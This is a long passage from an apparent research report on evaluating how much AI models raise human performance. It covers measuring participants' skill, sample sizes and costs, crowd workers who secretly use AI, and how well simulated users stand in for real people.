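People can be skilled in a field without having experience with AI, and vice versa. An excellent accountant, for example, may never have used a chatbot. In the Kenyan trial, the adviser's effect depended on how well the business had been doing, but Otis and colleagues found no evidence that it depended on whether the owner had used ChatGPT before.

Confusing task skill with skill at using AI can produce a false conclusion. Suppose a model adds 10 points to the score of anyone who uses AI regularly and nothing to anyone else's, whatever their skill at the task. If 80% of the novices in a sample are regular users and only 20% of the experts are, the novices will gain 8 points on average and the experts 2. Researchers who recorded only task skill would wrongly conclude that the model suits novices rather than people who know how to use it.

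Researchers can often measure task skill from existing records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined the support workers' speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction, and averaged them over three months to reduce the effect of luck. If there are no such records, participants can first take a test without AI, as the consultants did. The test should contain several tasks, none of which appear in the main evaluation.

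Skill with AI is harder to measure. Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked the consultants how often they used ChatGPT and how familiar they were with writing prompts and with how language models work. Such questions are easy to ask, but people can use a tool every day without using it well. METR's developers still misjudged AI's effect on their speed after weeks of using it in the trial. A few practice tasks with a model would be a more direct test, particularly if some of the model's answers were wrong and researchers recorded who noticed. People who are good at the task will notice more of these errors, so separating skill with AI from skill at the task also requires scores without AI and a suitable statistical model.

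Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift studies, and collected four ways of dealing with differences in AI skill:

- admit only people with a certain level of skill,
- group people by experience and randomize within each group,
- train everyone before the trial, or
- adjust for skill in the analysis.

Randomizing within groups is the best default, since it gives both arms the same mix of people without excluding anyone. If a trial admits only skilled users or trains everyone, its results apply only to skilled or trained people. Adjusting for skill afterwards requires measuring it before the trial, because using the AI during the trial may change it.

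Training can also have mixed effects. In the consultants' experiment, a third group had GPT-4 and also received videos and documents about writing prompts. They did slightly better on the shoe tasks than consultants who had GPT-4 without the training, but 60% of them solved the business case, compared with 70.6% of those without it. The difference on the business case could be chance (*p* = 0.08). Still, it is a reason for any training to include cases where the model fails, and to check afterwards whether participants can recognize them.

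### Describing the people in a baseline

Human-parity benchmarks have a similar problem, since a "human score" may come from crowd workers or from professors. In 2025, Kevin Wei and others called for more rigorous human baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, lists details that a report should give:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how researchers recruited them
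- what resources they could use
- how their test differed from the model's

A report without a human baseline should explain why it has none.

*STREAM* does not cover randomized trials of people using AI. For those, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to say whether a result applies to novices or experts, and to people with or without experience of AI. A centaur evaluation needs to report both sets of details, along with any training participants received. Otherwise a buyer can't tell whether the participants resemble the people who will use the system.

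### Choosing a group for the decision

No single group suits every purpose.

| People measured | Decision they suit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A representative sample of users | whether to offer a system to everyone | the average can hide people who lose |
| A fixed panel of experts | which model a profession should use | its members learn the test and the tools |
| Several skill bands, each with its own result | which staff should get a system | each band needs enough people |
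| The best available user | how far a system could go in practised hands | the top score is partly luck |
| People like a probable attacker | whether a model needs stronger safeguards | researchers can't recruit real attackers |

Participants should represent the people whose work with AI the evaluation is meant to measure. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) had 2,234 people make advertisements with either an AI agent or another person, and they describe these participants as representative of the American population. That sample is good for learning how the public works with agents, but an advertising agency would learn more from people who make advertisements for a living.

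For a public leaderboard, results by skill band are usually the most useful, because each buyer can weight them to match its own staff. A firm with 10% novices would calculate an uplift of 2 points for model X and 9.8 for model Y. The bands also show losses that an average hides, as in Kenya. But splitting a sample into four equal bands makes each band's uncertainty interval about twice as wide as the whole sample's, so a small study may be able to support only two or three broad bands.

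Testing the best users helps to estimate how well people might use a model a few years after its release, which many safety studies leave unclear. Developers need some idea of this because a release is hard to undo. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that researchers often confuse this later performance with how well people use AI today. To reduce the role of luck, researchers should pick the best users on one set of tasks and score them on another. A company buying software for next month should give more weight to how its ordinary staff perform.

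To study misuse, researchers have to recruit substitutes for real attackers, such as students or professionals, whose motives and resources differ from an attacker's. Novices are the right group for testing whether a model would let many more people attempt an attack, but trained biologists are better for testing whether it would help someone who is already close to succeeding. Participants' average performance can also mislead, because a single capable attacker may be enough to cause the harm.

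### When the reference group changes

People learn to use AI between one evaluation and the next, and sometimes during the same one. The support workers who at first followed the fewest suggestions increased the share they followed by more than half within five months. Performance without AI can change too. When the assistant was down, workers who had used it for about three months still handled chats faster than before they had it. The estimates are noisy because breakdowns were rare, but they suggest that *H* can become outdated as well as *T*.

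Keeping the same panel does not prevent this, because its members gain experience too. Organisers could recruit new people who fit a fixed description, such as "no more than 20 hours of AI use", but if most people in the profession come to use AI daily, anyone who still fits it will be increasingly unusual. Those with the most AI experience may also refuse to join a group that works without AI. If organisers instead recruit typical users each year, the results stay relevant but mix changes in the people with changes in the models.

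Organisers can separate the two by retesting an old model. Suppose last year's participants scored 60 with the old model and this year's score 70 with a new one, on equally difficult tasks. If some of this year's participants are randomly assigned the old model and score 66, the new model adds 4 points for current users. The other 6 points come from changes in the people. This works only if the old model is still available in the same form. Developers could give researchers access to fixed versions, which Paskov and colleagues list as a possible solution. In the Sierra Leone trial, Google deliberately let the model change partway through, as it would in an ordinary classroom. This made the trial more realistic, but the results can't show how much each version of Gemini contributed.

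## Cost, sample size and recruitment

A developer can run a standalone benchmark on a new model overnight, but researchers have to recruit and pay people again each time they repeat a team test. The number of people they need depends mainly on how small a difference they want to detect.

For a trial with two equal groups, Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the standard formula:

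people per group = 2 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the effect size. The value of *z*₁ depends on how often the researchers will accept a false alarm. It is 1.96 at the usual 5% significance level, where one trial in twenty would report a difference even if none existed. The value of *z*₂ depends on the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*, and is 0.84 for 80% power. With these values,

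people per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Halving the effect size therefore quadruples the number of people needed. The table shows how much two groups would be paid if each person worked for two hours.

| Effect size | People per group | Pay at $50 an hour | Pay at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | $12,600 | $37,800 |
| 0.2 | 392 | $78,400 | $235,200 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | $314,000 | $942,000 |

The sample size in the top row is enough for many comparisons of AI with no AI, since the average uplift in the 2024 meta-analysis was 0.64. Two good models may differ by only 0.1, so comparing them could require the sample size in the bottom row.

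Someone also has to grade the work. If an expert paid $150 an hour spends 20 minutes on each person's answers, grading adds $39,200 to the trial in the middle row, and adding a second expert to check the first doubles the grading cost. Short online tasks that a program can score are far cheaper. For *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), 304 people spent a median of 32 minutes deciding whether to change their answers after seeing an AI's, at about $13.51 an hour. That comes to roughly $2,200 in pay.

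### What small trials miss

Most trials are smaller than the middle row requires. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with the people who ran them. The samples ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three exceeded 1,000. By the formula, a trial with 110 people in two equal groups has 80% power only for effects of about 0.53 or more. Studies of how people use computers are often even smaller. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a 2016 count in which leading user studies had a median sample of 20. Two groups of ten can reliably detect only effects of about 1.3 or more, which are rare.

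Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. According to *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019), when the same 20 people work in both conditions, the observed effect must exceed 0.47 to be significant. If journals print only significant results, every published effect from such experiments will exceed 0.47, however small the true effect is. Brysbaert cites a project that repeated 28 psychology experiments and found an average effect of 0.15, compared with 0.6 in the originals. A researcher who trusted the 0.6 would recruit 44 people per group, when detecting an effect of 0.15 takes about 700 per group.

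A pilot study can show whether people understand the instructions, but it gives little information about how large the effect will be. Brysbaert gives the example of research on whether older adults know more words than younger ones, where studies of about 20 people found effects from −1.5 to 2.5.

Ranking several models takes more people than comparing two. If three models are evenly spaced, with an effect size of 0.4 between the best and the worst, about 100 people per group would be enough to tell those two apart. In Brysbaert's simulations, it took 580 people per group, or 1,740 in all, to have an 80% chance of confirming the whole order. A leaderboard of ten closely matched models would need many more.

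Finding out whether a model helps novices more than experts is also expensive. The researcher has to compare two uplifts, each measured on half the sample, so detecting a gap between them takes about four times as many people as detecting an average uplift of the same size. If the gap is half as large as the average uplift, detecting it takes 16 times as many.

### Using the same people twice

The largest saving comes from having each person work in both conditions. Differences in general skill then drop out of the comparison, as they do when radiologists read the same scans with and without software. If *r* is the correlation between people's scores in the two conditions,

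people in all ≈ 15.7 × (1 − *r*) ÷ *d*²

With a correlation of 0.7, detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 118 people instead of 784. That is 85% fewer people, but each works for four hours instead of two, so total pay falls by 70%, to $23,600 at $50 an hour or $70,800 at $150. The correlation may be lower if equally skilled people differ widely in how well they use the AI. At 0.5, the trial would need 196 people.

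Working in one condition can affect how people do in the next, which researchers call carry-over. If everyone simply improves with practice, the organisers can cancel the effect by having half the people start with AI and half without. They can't cancel it when people learn different things depending on which condition comes first. Suppose the true uplift is 10 points, but people who start with AI learn something from it that adds 4 points to their later unaided score. Their measured uplift will be 6. People who start without AI will show the full 10, so the average will be 8, and adding participants won't correct the error.

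Such learning does happen. Customer-support workers, for example, stayed faster when their assistant was down. Two hours with a model should teach people less than those workers learned in months, but a break between sessions won't make them forget it. Researchers who suspect carry-over can discard the second session. That leaves an ordinary trial with 59 people in each group, which can detect effects of about 0.52. Carry-over is probably less of a problem when both conditions involve AI, because people learn similar lessons about prompting and checking from either model. This design therefore suits comparisons between models better than comparisons with no AI.

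Testing people's skill beforehand is a safer way to reduce the number of participants needed. Researchers keep two separate groups but adjust each person's result for their score on a pre-test, which multiplies the required number by 1 − *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between the pre-test and the final score. At a correlation of 0.7, the number needed per group falls from 392 to 200. That correlation may be optimistic, because Walters and colleagues calculated 464 such correlations from 20 health trials and found an average of 0.50, which reduces the number only to 294. However, their data were patients' reports of things like pain and mood, often made months apart, so two skill tests taken on the same day may correlate more strongly.

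The pre-test also takes paid time. If it adds an hour to the two-hour session, and its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with performance, the trial needs 1,764 hours in total, more than the 1,568 it would need without a pre-test. At a correlation of 0.7, the total is 1,200 hours. A long pre-test is worth paying for only if it predicts performance well or if the organisers can reuse the scores in later trials.

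Giving each person several tasks reduces the part of the score that is due to luck. Suppose lasting differences between people account for 30% of the variation in scores on a single task. If each person does five tasks, the variance of their average score is 0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 5 = 0.44 times the variance of a single-task score, so the trial needs about 173 people per group instead of 392. This saves money if the five tasks fit into the original two hours, but if each task takes two hours, the trial needs more than twice as many paid hours.

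Psychologists can collect many more answers from each person when tasks take seconds. *Visual working memory as the substrate for mental rotation* planned for an effect of 0.1, which required 1,600 usable answers per condition. The experiment could get these from 125 people, each answering 16 times with an expected accuracy of 80%. People can't repeat a longer task, such as debugging a program, 16 times in an afternoon.

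### A stricter standard of proof

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts practices from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering into 33 guidelines. One recommends a significance level of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about how AI affects people's performance. This raises *z*₁ to 2.81 and the 15.7 in the formula to 26.6. Detecting an effect of 0.2 then requires 666 people per group, and paying each person for two hours brings the total to about $133,000 at $50 an hour or $400,000 at $150. If researchers have no good estimate of the effect, the guidelines suggest planning for 0.3 to 0.4, which requires 296 people per group at 0.3 or 166 at 0.4.

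The argument for strictness is that early studies of AI set precedents, and researchers who can choose among many models, prompts and ways of analysing the data will sometimes find an effect by luck. The rule makes sense for a claim that others will build on, such as that AI speeds up lawyers in general. A law firm choosing between two models at the same price needs it less, because it has to pick one and may as well pick the higher scorer.

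In safety testing, the stricter significance level can do harm if people take "not significant" to mean "safe". A trial with 392 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 at the usual 0.05 level, but only about a 50% chance at 0.005. A developer who made that mistake would miss a real effect of that size about half the time. Under the guidelines, researchers should report exact probabilities and intervals, and call evidence suggestive or strong instead of passing or failing it. This partly guards against the mistake. Another suggestion in the guidelines is to use equivalence tests, which test for evidence that an effect is negligible. By Brysbaert's figures, showing that an effect lies between −0.2 and 0.2 takes two groups of 430 people.

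Several other guidelines help keep the comparison fair. Researchers should name one main outcome in advance, measure people's skill before assigning them to groups, and record who actually uses the AI. The control group should see the same interface with the AI features switched off, so that the benefits of a better screen layout aren't credited to the model. The paper acknowledges that following all 33 guidelines would be demanding for a small team. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

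### Sixteen practitioners on what goes wrong

Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges through their interviews and rated how much each stems from the nature of language models. A "low" rating in the table means the usual remedies from other fields still mostly work, and "medium" means they are not enough.

| Challenge | Specific to language models | A proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Finding realistic tasks and outcomes | Low | Shared task libraries |
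| Deciding what the control group may use | Medium | Agreed conventions for control groups |
| Recruiting the right people | Low | Studying phased product launches |
| Differences in skill with AI | Medium | Measuring it, or training everyone |
| Models that change during the study | High | Fixed model versions |
| Controls who use AI, or groups that share tips | Medium | Monitoring and separation |
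| People's expectations of AI | Medium | Statistical checks afterwards |
| Missing details in published reports | Low | Tiered access to sensitive details |
| Applying results to later models | Low | Fixed versions and clear control groups |

The table shows eight of the nine solutions the experts proposed. The ninth is to use AI to speed up the research, for example by having agents try out a study before people do. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement. Of the 53 experts they approached, 16 took part, and only one worked at an AI company.

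Only the problem of models changing received the highest rating. A drug keeps the same formula throughout a trial, but a company can alter a model, its safety filters or its hidden instructions without telling anyone. One interviewee, who was preparing a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests although its name hadn't changed, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If an update halfway through a trial raises the uplift from 10 points to 20, the measured uplift will be about 15, which is wrong for both versions. The groups remain comparable if everyone gets the update at once, but the comparison may be unfair if some participants get it before others.

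Developers could prevent this by keeping a version unchanged for the length of a study and labelling both the model and the software around it. Researchers can already do the same with models they can download, though these are usually not the strongest. Fixing the version makes clear which model the result describes, but doesn't make the result any more current.

### Participants who secretly use AI

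If a share *c* of the control group secretly uses AI and gets its full benefit, the trial measures only 1 − *c* of the true uplift. With 10% cheating, an effect of 0.20 shrinks to 0.18, and detecting it takes 485 people per group instead of 392. Recruiting the extra people restores the trial's power, but the estimate is still too low.

How often crowd workers cheat depends heavily on where researchers find them. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to measure this cheating directly. It looked at workers on Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid online studies. With the workers' permission, the researchers matched the chat histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users with records of their 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used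 it for at least one. The most frequent 5% of users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

AI use can be much more common on other sites. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same short survey about drones to people on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older site for small online jobs. Based on signs such as pasted text, they suspected that fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk used AI. If 80% of a control group got the full benefit of AI, an effect of 0.20 would be measured as 0.04. Answers from bots with no person involved seem to be less common. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as coming from bots, but around 16% of 400 from a thirteenth.

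The 1% figure may be too low for a team benchmark. Sehgal and colleagues found that assistance was more likely in longer, better-paid studies, and a serious test of uplift is both longer and better paid. They also saw only ChatGPT histories, although about three-quarters of the workers reported using another AI service more than once a month.

Workers have little to lose by cheating. Researchers paid the worker for all 60 submissions where Sehgal and colleagues could confirm that the instructions banned AI and that a decision on payment had been made. Detection is largely guesswork. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 had seen answers they believed AI had written, most often because of the style or because the worker finished unusually fast. Style is an unreliable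 sign, because a worker can disguise it with a good prompt and an honest worker may write fluently.

Simple precautions against AI use have mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone did. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but made the answers worse. Sehgal and colleagues recommend vetting workers by their record across many studies, which could remove most of the problem by excluding a few people. In a centaur evaluation, a crude filter would exclude the people with the most AI experience, because the workers who used ChatGPT most were also the most likely to use it on studies. Organisers should exclude people for breaking a rule, not for using AI heavily.

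Supervision works better if the organisers can afford it. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested lending participants restricted laptops, keeping the groups apart, and letting people admit to cheating at the end without losing their pay. Large bonuses for high scores make supervision harder because they give participants more reason to cheat. Yet *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives can dramatically affect performance, and suggests matching pay to skill and adding bonuses for milestones. Organisers who tie pay to results therefore need to budget for monitoring as well.

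### Scarce experts and late results

In some professions, too few people will take part for any amount organisers are likely to pay. One interviewed researcher wanted to study how lawyers use AI but recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Offering more money may not help, as METR found when developers objected to working without AI. Organisers can give a few experts many tasks each, but, as with radiologists, they can't learn from the extra cases how much the benefit varies between experts.

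An ethics board usually has to approve the study before it begins. Under the guidelines, researchers should tell participants about the AI and any recording of their activity, get their active consent, and offer the control group access to the AI afterwards. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that ethics review, the experiments and the interpretation could take weeks to months in total. Organisers who plan to repeat a test could ask a board to approve the whole series, with further review only when the tasks or risks change.

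The model may be out of date by the time the results appear. Xu and Malkin collected their data in July and August 2025, and every major provider released new models before the two had finished their analysis. Reviewers may then ask for a newer model, but a study with human participants is "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run," as one interviewee put it, and the researchers have to find new participants.

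A ranking of two models is of little use once neither is available, but findings about how people use chatbots may stay useful for longer. One such finding is that people leave out symptoms when they ask a chatbot for medical advice.

### Making regular tests affordable

Testing several models at once saves money because they can share a control group. Testing five models in separate trials would take 3,920 people to detect an uplift of 0.2 in each. A single trial with five AI groups and one control group would take 2,352. That trial could measure each model's uplift, but it would be too small to rank models that are close together.

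Shared task libraries would spread the cost of writing and checking tasks, and one interviewed expert expected "huge economies of scale", but the libraries would not reduce what organisers pay participants. Once the tasks are public, developers may train on them and regular participants may remember them, so the libraries would need a supply of new tasks of known difficulty.

A standing panel, a group of people who agree to take part repeatedly, would help more with the main cost. Organisers would recruit and vet its members once, and could use their earlier scores as a pre-test at no extra cost. For general tasks, a pool seems to exist already. Prolific's *Your Models Are Outgrowing Your Evaluations* (2026) advertises more than 200,000 verified participants in 45 countries, though Prolific is describing its own service. Organisers would probably have to build a panel of specialists themselves.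 If 118 professionals at $150 an hour each worked for two hours with a new model and two with the old one, a comparison every quarter would cost about $283,000 a year in pay. That is a lot for a university laboratory but very little for a leading AI developer. A panel of this size would detect gaps of 0.2 if the correlation is 0.7. Detecting a gap of 0.1 would take 471 people and four times the money.

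Competitions are cheaper because entrants work for prizes or prestige. If organisers assigned the models at random, they could compare models fairly among the entrants. But keen competitors will want to choose their own tools, and few are likely to volunteer for the group without AI. Competitions are therefore better for showing what skilled people can do with a model than for measuring uplift.

Companies can get large samples most cheaply. They often release products in stages, and one of the interviewed experts pointed out that they could turn a staged release into an experiment at little extra cost. A company that chose at random who got a new model first could detect an effect as small as 0.05 with 6,280 users in each group, and it wouldn't have to pay them. Outside researchers can't run such a test without the company's help, and the test covers only outcomes the company records, such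 as whether a customer's problem was solved.

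## Simulated people in place of human participants

Since people account for most of the cost of a team test, many researchers replace them with simulated users, which are language models that play the person. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) put the cost of one mathematics-tutoring conversation at $5.33 with a paid participant and $0.09 with a simulated one. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using simulated users to try out many designs before recruiting anyone. The saving is useful only if simulated users lead to the same conclusions as real people, and several studies have now compared the two on the same tasks.

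### How to build a simulated user

The simplest way to simulate a user is to prompt an ordinary chat model. The prompt gives it a goal, such as returning a pair of shoes, and the facts a customer would know. A program passes messages between this model and the assistant under test until the simulated user ends the conversation or reaches a limit. The assistant doesn't see the goal and has to work it out from the messages, as it would with a person. Researchers often add a persona, for example by telling the model to be impatient and expect short answers.

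Chat models are trained to behave as assistants, so they play users unconvincingly. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model to predict what the user wrote next in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models.

A weaker model can also stand in for a worker who needs help. Its limited ability substitutes for limited human skill, but it does not imitate how a person writes.

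### CentaurBench and the weaker worker

CentaurBench, released in August 2026, uses a weaker model in place of human participants. On seven tasks based on real work, each assistant model wrote guidance for the same weaker model, which then produced the finished piece. In a separate automation condition, the assistant did the work itself. A panel of language models compared the results in pairs, using a rubric for each task, with the source of each result hidden. Wongchamcharoen and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times.

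Models' rankings as advisers correlated only modestly with their rankings as workers. Only one assistant's guidance was better than none on average, and on three of the seven tasks the weaker model ranked higher with no guidance than with any assistant's guidance. If the weaker model were a person, this last result would be called negative uplift from every assistant, although a ranking doesn't show how large the loss was.

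No people took part, so these results can't show which model helps people most, or whether its advice would harm them. A person can ignore bad advice, ask what it means or look something up. A model given the same advice in its prompt may follow it, which would make bad advice look more harmful than it is. The error could also go the other way, because the model reads all of a long answer while a busy person may skim it. The judges were also models, and their ratings may differ from those of a client or manager.

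CentaurBench provides evidence that doing a job well and helping another agent do it are different abilities. This is useful to a company that has a strong model direct cheaper ones. For human work it is still a hypothesis, but researchers could test it inexpensively by giving the same written guidance to human workers and checking whether the assistants rank in the same order.

### Training against simulated users

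Developers also use simulated users to train assistants, and a few have then tested the result on people. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, wanted an assistant that asks what the user needs instead of guessing. Ordinary training rewards each reply separately, so a complete-looking answer tends to score better than a useful question. They rewarded a reply for what happened afterwards:

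reward = average over simulated continuations of (task score − length penalty + judge's rating)

For each possible reply, GPT-4o-mini played the user for the next few turns, and a program scored the resulting conversation. The score was based on how well the outcome matched a reference answer, a penalty that grew with the amount of text, and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. Simulating two turns ahead gave a good balance between quality and computation.

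With simulated users, the trained assistants scored 18.5% higher on the tasks than the best untrained alternative. Wu and colleagues then had 201 crowd workers write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. People who used the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original model. Prompting the original model to ask more questions didn't produce the same reduction in time, and some users complained that it repeated itself. These results are good evidence that training with simulated users can carry over to real ones. But nobody wrote without AI, so the study doesn't measure uplift, and the participants graded their own documents.

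Suh and colleagues followed a similar procedure with people and got a less encouraging result for prompted simulated users. They trained copies of one small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. Then 283 people wrote with two assistants side by side and picked the better reply at each turn. Judge models also scored the assistants out of 100 in conversations with simulated users.

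| Assistant's training partner | Score with prompted user | Score with user model trained on real messages | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Prompted user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| User model trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

If Suh and colleagues had tested only with the prompted user, the two trained assistants would have looked equally good and far better than the original. But people could hardly tell the first from the original. Adding personas and real opening messages made the prompted user better for training, though still not as good as the user model trained on real messages. Using a larger model helped with the trained user but brought no significant improvement with the prompted one.

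It isn't clear why a prompted user was good enough for Wu and colleagues but not for Suh and colleagues. They used different assistants and different measures of success. One possible reason is that Wu and colleagues also scored the outcome against a reference answer and penalised length, so their assistant had less to gain from merely pleasing the simulated user. Neither group could have known how well its assistant would work with people without testing it with them.

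### How well simulated users predict real results

For evaluation, a simulated user only has to produce the scores that real people would have produced. Chang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could do this on the exam questions they had turned into conversations with a chatbot. They gave GPT-4o a question and asked it to write a user's first message. After each reply from the chatbot, GPT-4o either sent another message or gave a final answer. They then trained a second version on the human conversations about 237 of the questions, and tested both versions on the remaining 159. Both had to generate each conversation from the beginning, which is harder than continuing one that a person had started.

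The table shows how closely three cheap measures tracked the accuracy of real people using each chatbot, question by question.

| Correlation with real team accuracy | GPT-4o as chatbot | Llama-3.1-8b as chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Prompted simulated user | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on human conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The prompted simulated user predicted how well people would do less accurately than the chatbot's standalone score did. Its main failing was that it didn't make the mistakes people make, so it greatly overestimated their performance. Training the simulated user fixed much of this. For Llama, though, the trained user was only slightly more accurate than the standalone score, and with about 125 questions that difference could be due to chance.

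In the medical study, Bean and colleagues replaced each of their participants with a model told to act as the patient. The chatbots scored better with these simulated patients than with people. The simulated results varied less than the human ones and were only weakly correlated with them. A developer who relied on the simulation would have missed the main failure that the human study found.

SimulatorArena gives the most favourable evidence for simulated users. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowd workers used nine AI assistants for help with mathematics or writing a document, then rated the assistants. GPT-4o repeated the conversations in the role of the user, and a separate copy of it rated the assistants. With a plain prompt, the correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Adding a detailed profile of each user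 raised it to 0.77 and 0.70. The profiles covered traits such as message length, how the person gave feedback and which mathematical concepts they understood. The full profile worked best for writing, while a profile of interaction style alone worked best for tutoring.

These figures may overstate how closely simulated users match real people. They compare averages for 27 groups of conversations, such as one model's results on problems of one difficulty, and averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals. GPT-4o also extracted each profile from the conversation that the simulated user was meant to repeat, so a profile of a student who stayed confused may already reveal that the tutor did badly. In the writing task, people rated all but two weak assistants similarly, so a simulated user could achieve a fairly high correlation just by spotting those two.

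Dou and colleagues then ranked 18 assistants using their best simulated users. On the quality of the writing conversations, 17 of the 18 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10. Those scores are too close to be of much help in choosing among the 17, although the ranking does identify one bad assistant.

Training seems to help with ratings as well as with scores. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tested simulated users on the same 909 conversations and found that trained ones' ratings matched people's better than prompted ones' did, whatever the size of the model. The simulated users were given the real conversations to rate, so the test didn't check whether they could have produced them.

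### Too articulate, too patient and too well informed

Two studies explain much of the disagreement between simulated and real results. Both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves airline or shop customers, normally played by a language model, and must make the right changes to their records. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer on all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, gave 18 of the shop tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

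Their measurements, together with those from SimulatorArena, show how differently people and prompted models write.

| | People | Simulated users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message, mathematics tutoring | 15.5 | 89.5 | Dou and colleagues |
| Words per message, writing a document | 32.6 | 123.9 | Dou and colleagues |
| Customer messages that are short | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
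| Customer messages that are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Customer messages that ask a question | 9.8% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |

Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a real customer might mention only a return. When the agent made a mistake, simulated customers politely tried another approach, while people complained. All of this makes the agent's job easier. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on as many as 77.8% with simulated customers. Simulated customers also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1, for example, overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale.

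Neither more capable models nor four models built specially to imitate people reliably made more realistic customers. One of the four, UserLM-8B, was trained on real users' messages from WildChat, yet it sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. Suh and colleagues got good results from similar training, and the difference is probably due to the task. Their user model was trained on open-ended chat and their participants did open-ended writing, whereas τ-bench customers must follow complicated instructions about flights and refunds. Training on real messages probably helps most on conversations like those in the training data.

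Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the faults with a prompt describing a persona based on their own findings. Some habits became more human, but the overall match with people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. Different groups of people scored 92.7 against one another on the same index.

Changing only the model that plays the customer can change the result. Seshadri and colleagues found that GPT-4o, as the agent, succeeded on 67.0% of the shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. That gap of about nine points is larger than many gaps between adjacent models on a leaderboard.

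They also found that simulated customers underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks. People succeeded with the agent on 30.8% of tasks where it had failed in all five simulated attempts. Some of that gap is expected, because tasks chosen for five failures in a row will include a few where the agent was unlucky. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the gap on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, where people succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

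Uniformity matters most for people whom the simulation represents badly. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white Americans who spoke standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English, a difference that a single simulated customer would have hidden. The simulation's average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

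Simulation can even lead developers to fix the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the human ones. Most failures with human customers began with the customer, who might misunderstand something or leave out part of the request. An agent that checked what the customer meant could prevent some of these failures, but a developer who saw only simulated conversations would have little reason to build one.

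The human participants in both studies were also role-playing. Someone who has really lost a suitcase may be less patient than a paid participant, so the true gap could be wider.

### The other Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) presented Centaur, a well-known model of human behaviour that is unrelated to centaur evaluations despite its name. Binz and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than psychologists' own models did. Binz and colleagues suggested using it to try out experiments before running them on people.

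In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova and colleagues tested whether Centaur could serve as a synthetic participant. They accept that it predicts well, but found that the behaviour it generates on its own differs systematically from people's. When Centaur predicts someone's twentieth choice, it has the nineteen choices that the person really made, but as a synthetic participant it has only its own earlier choices, so a small error can affect everything that follows. Most of the 160 experiments also involved simple choices under fixed rules, and even a perfect imitation of those would not show how a person would question a chatbot about a tax return.

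### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

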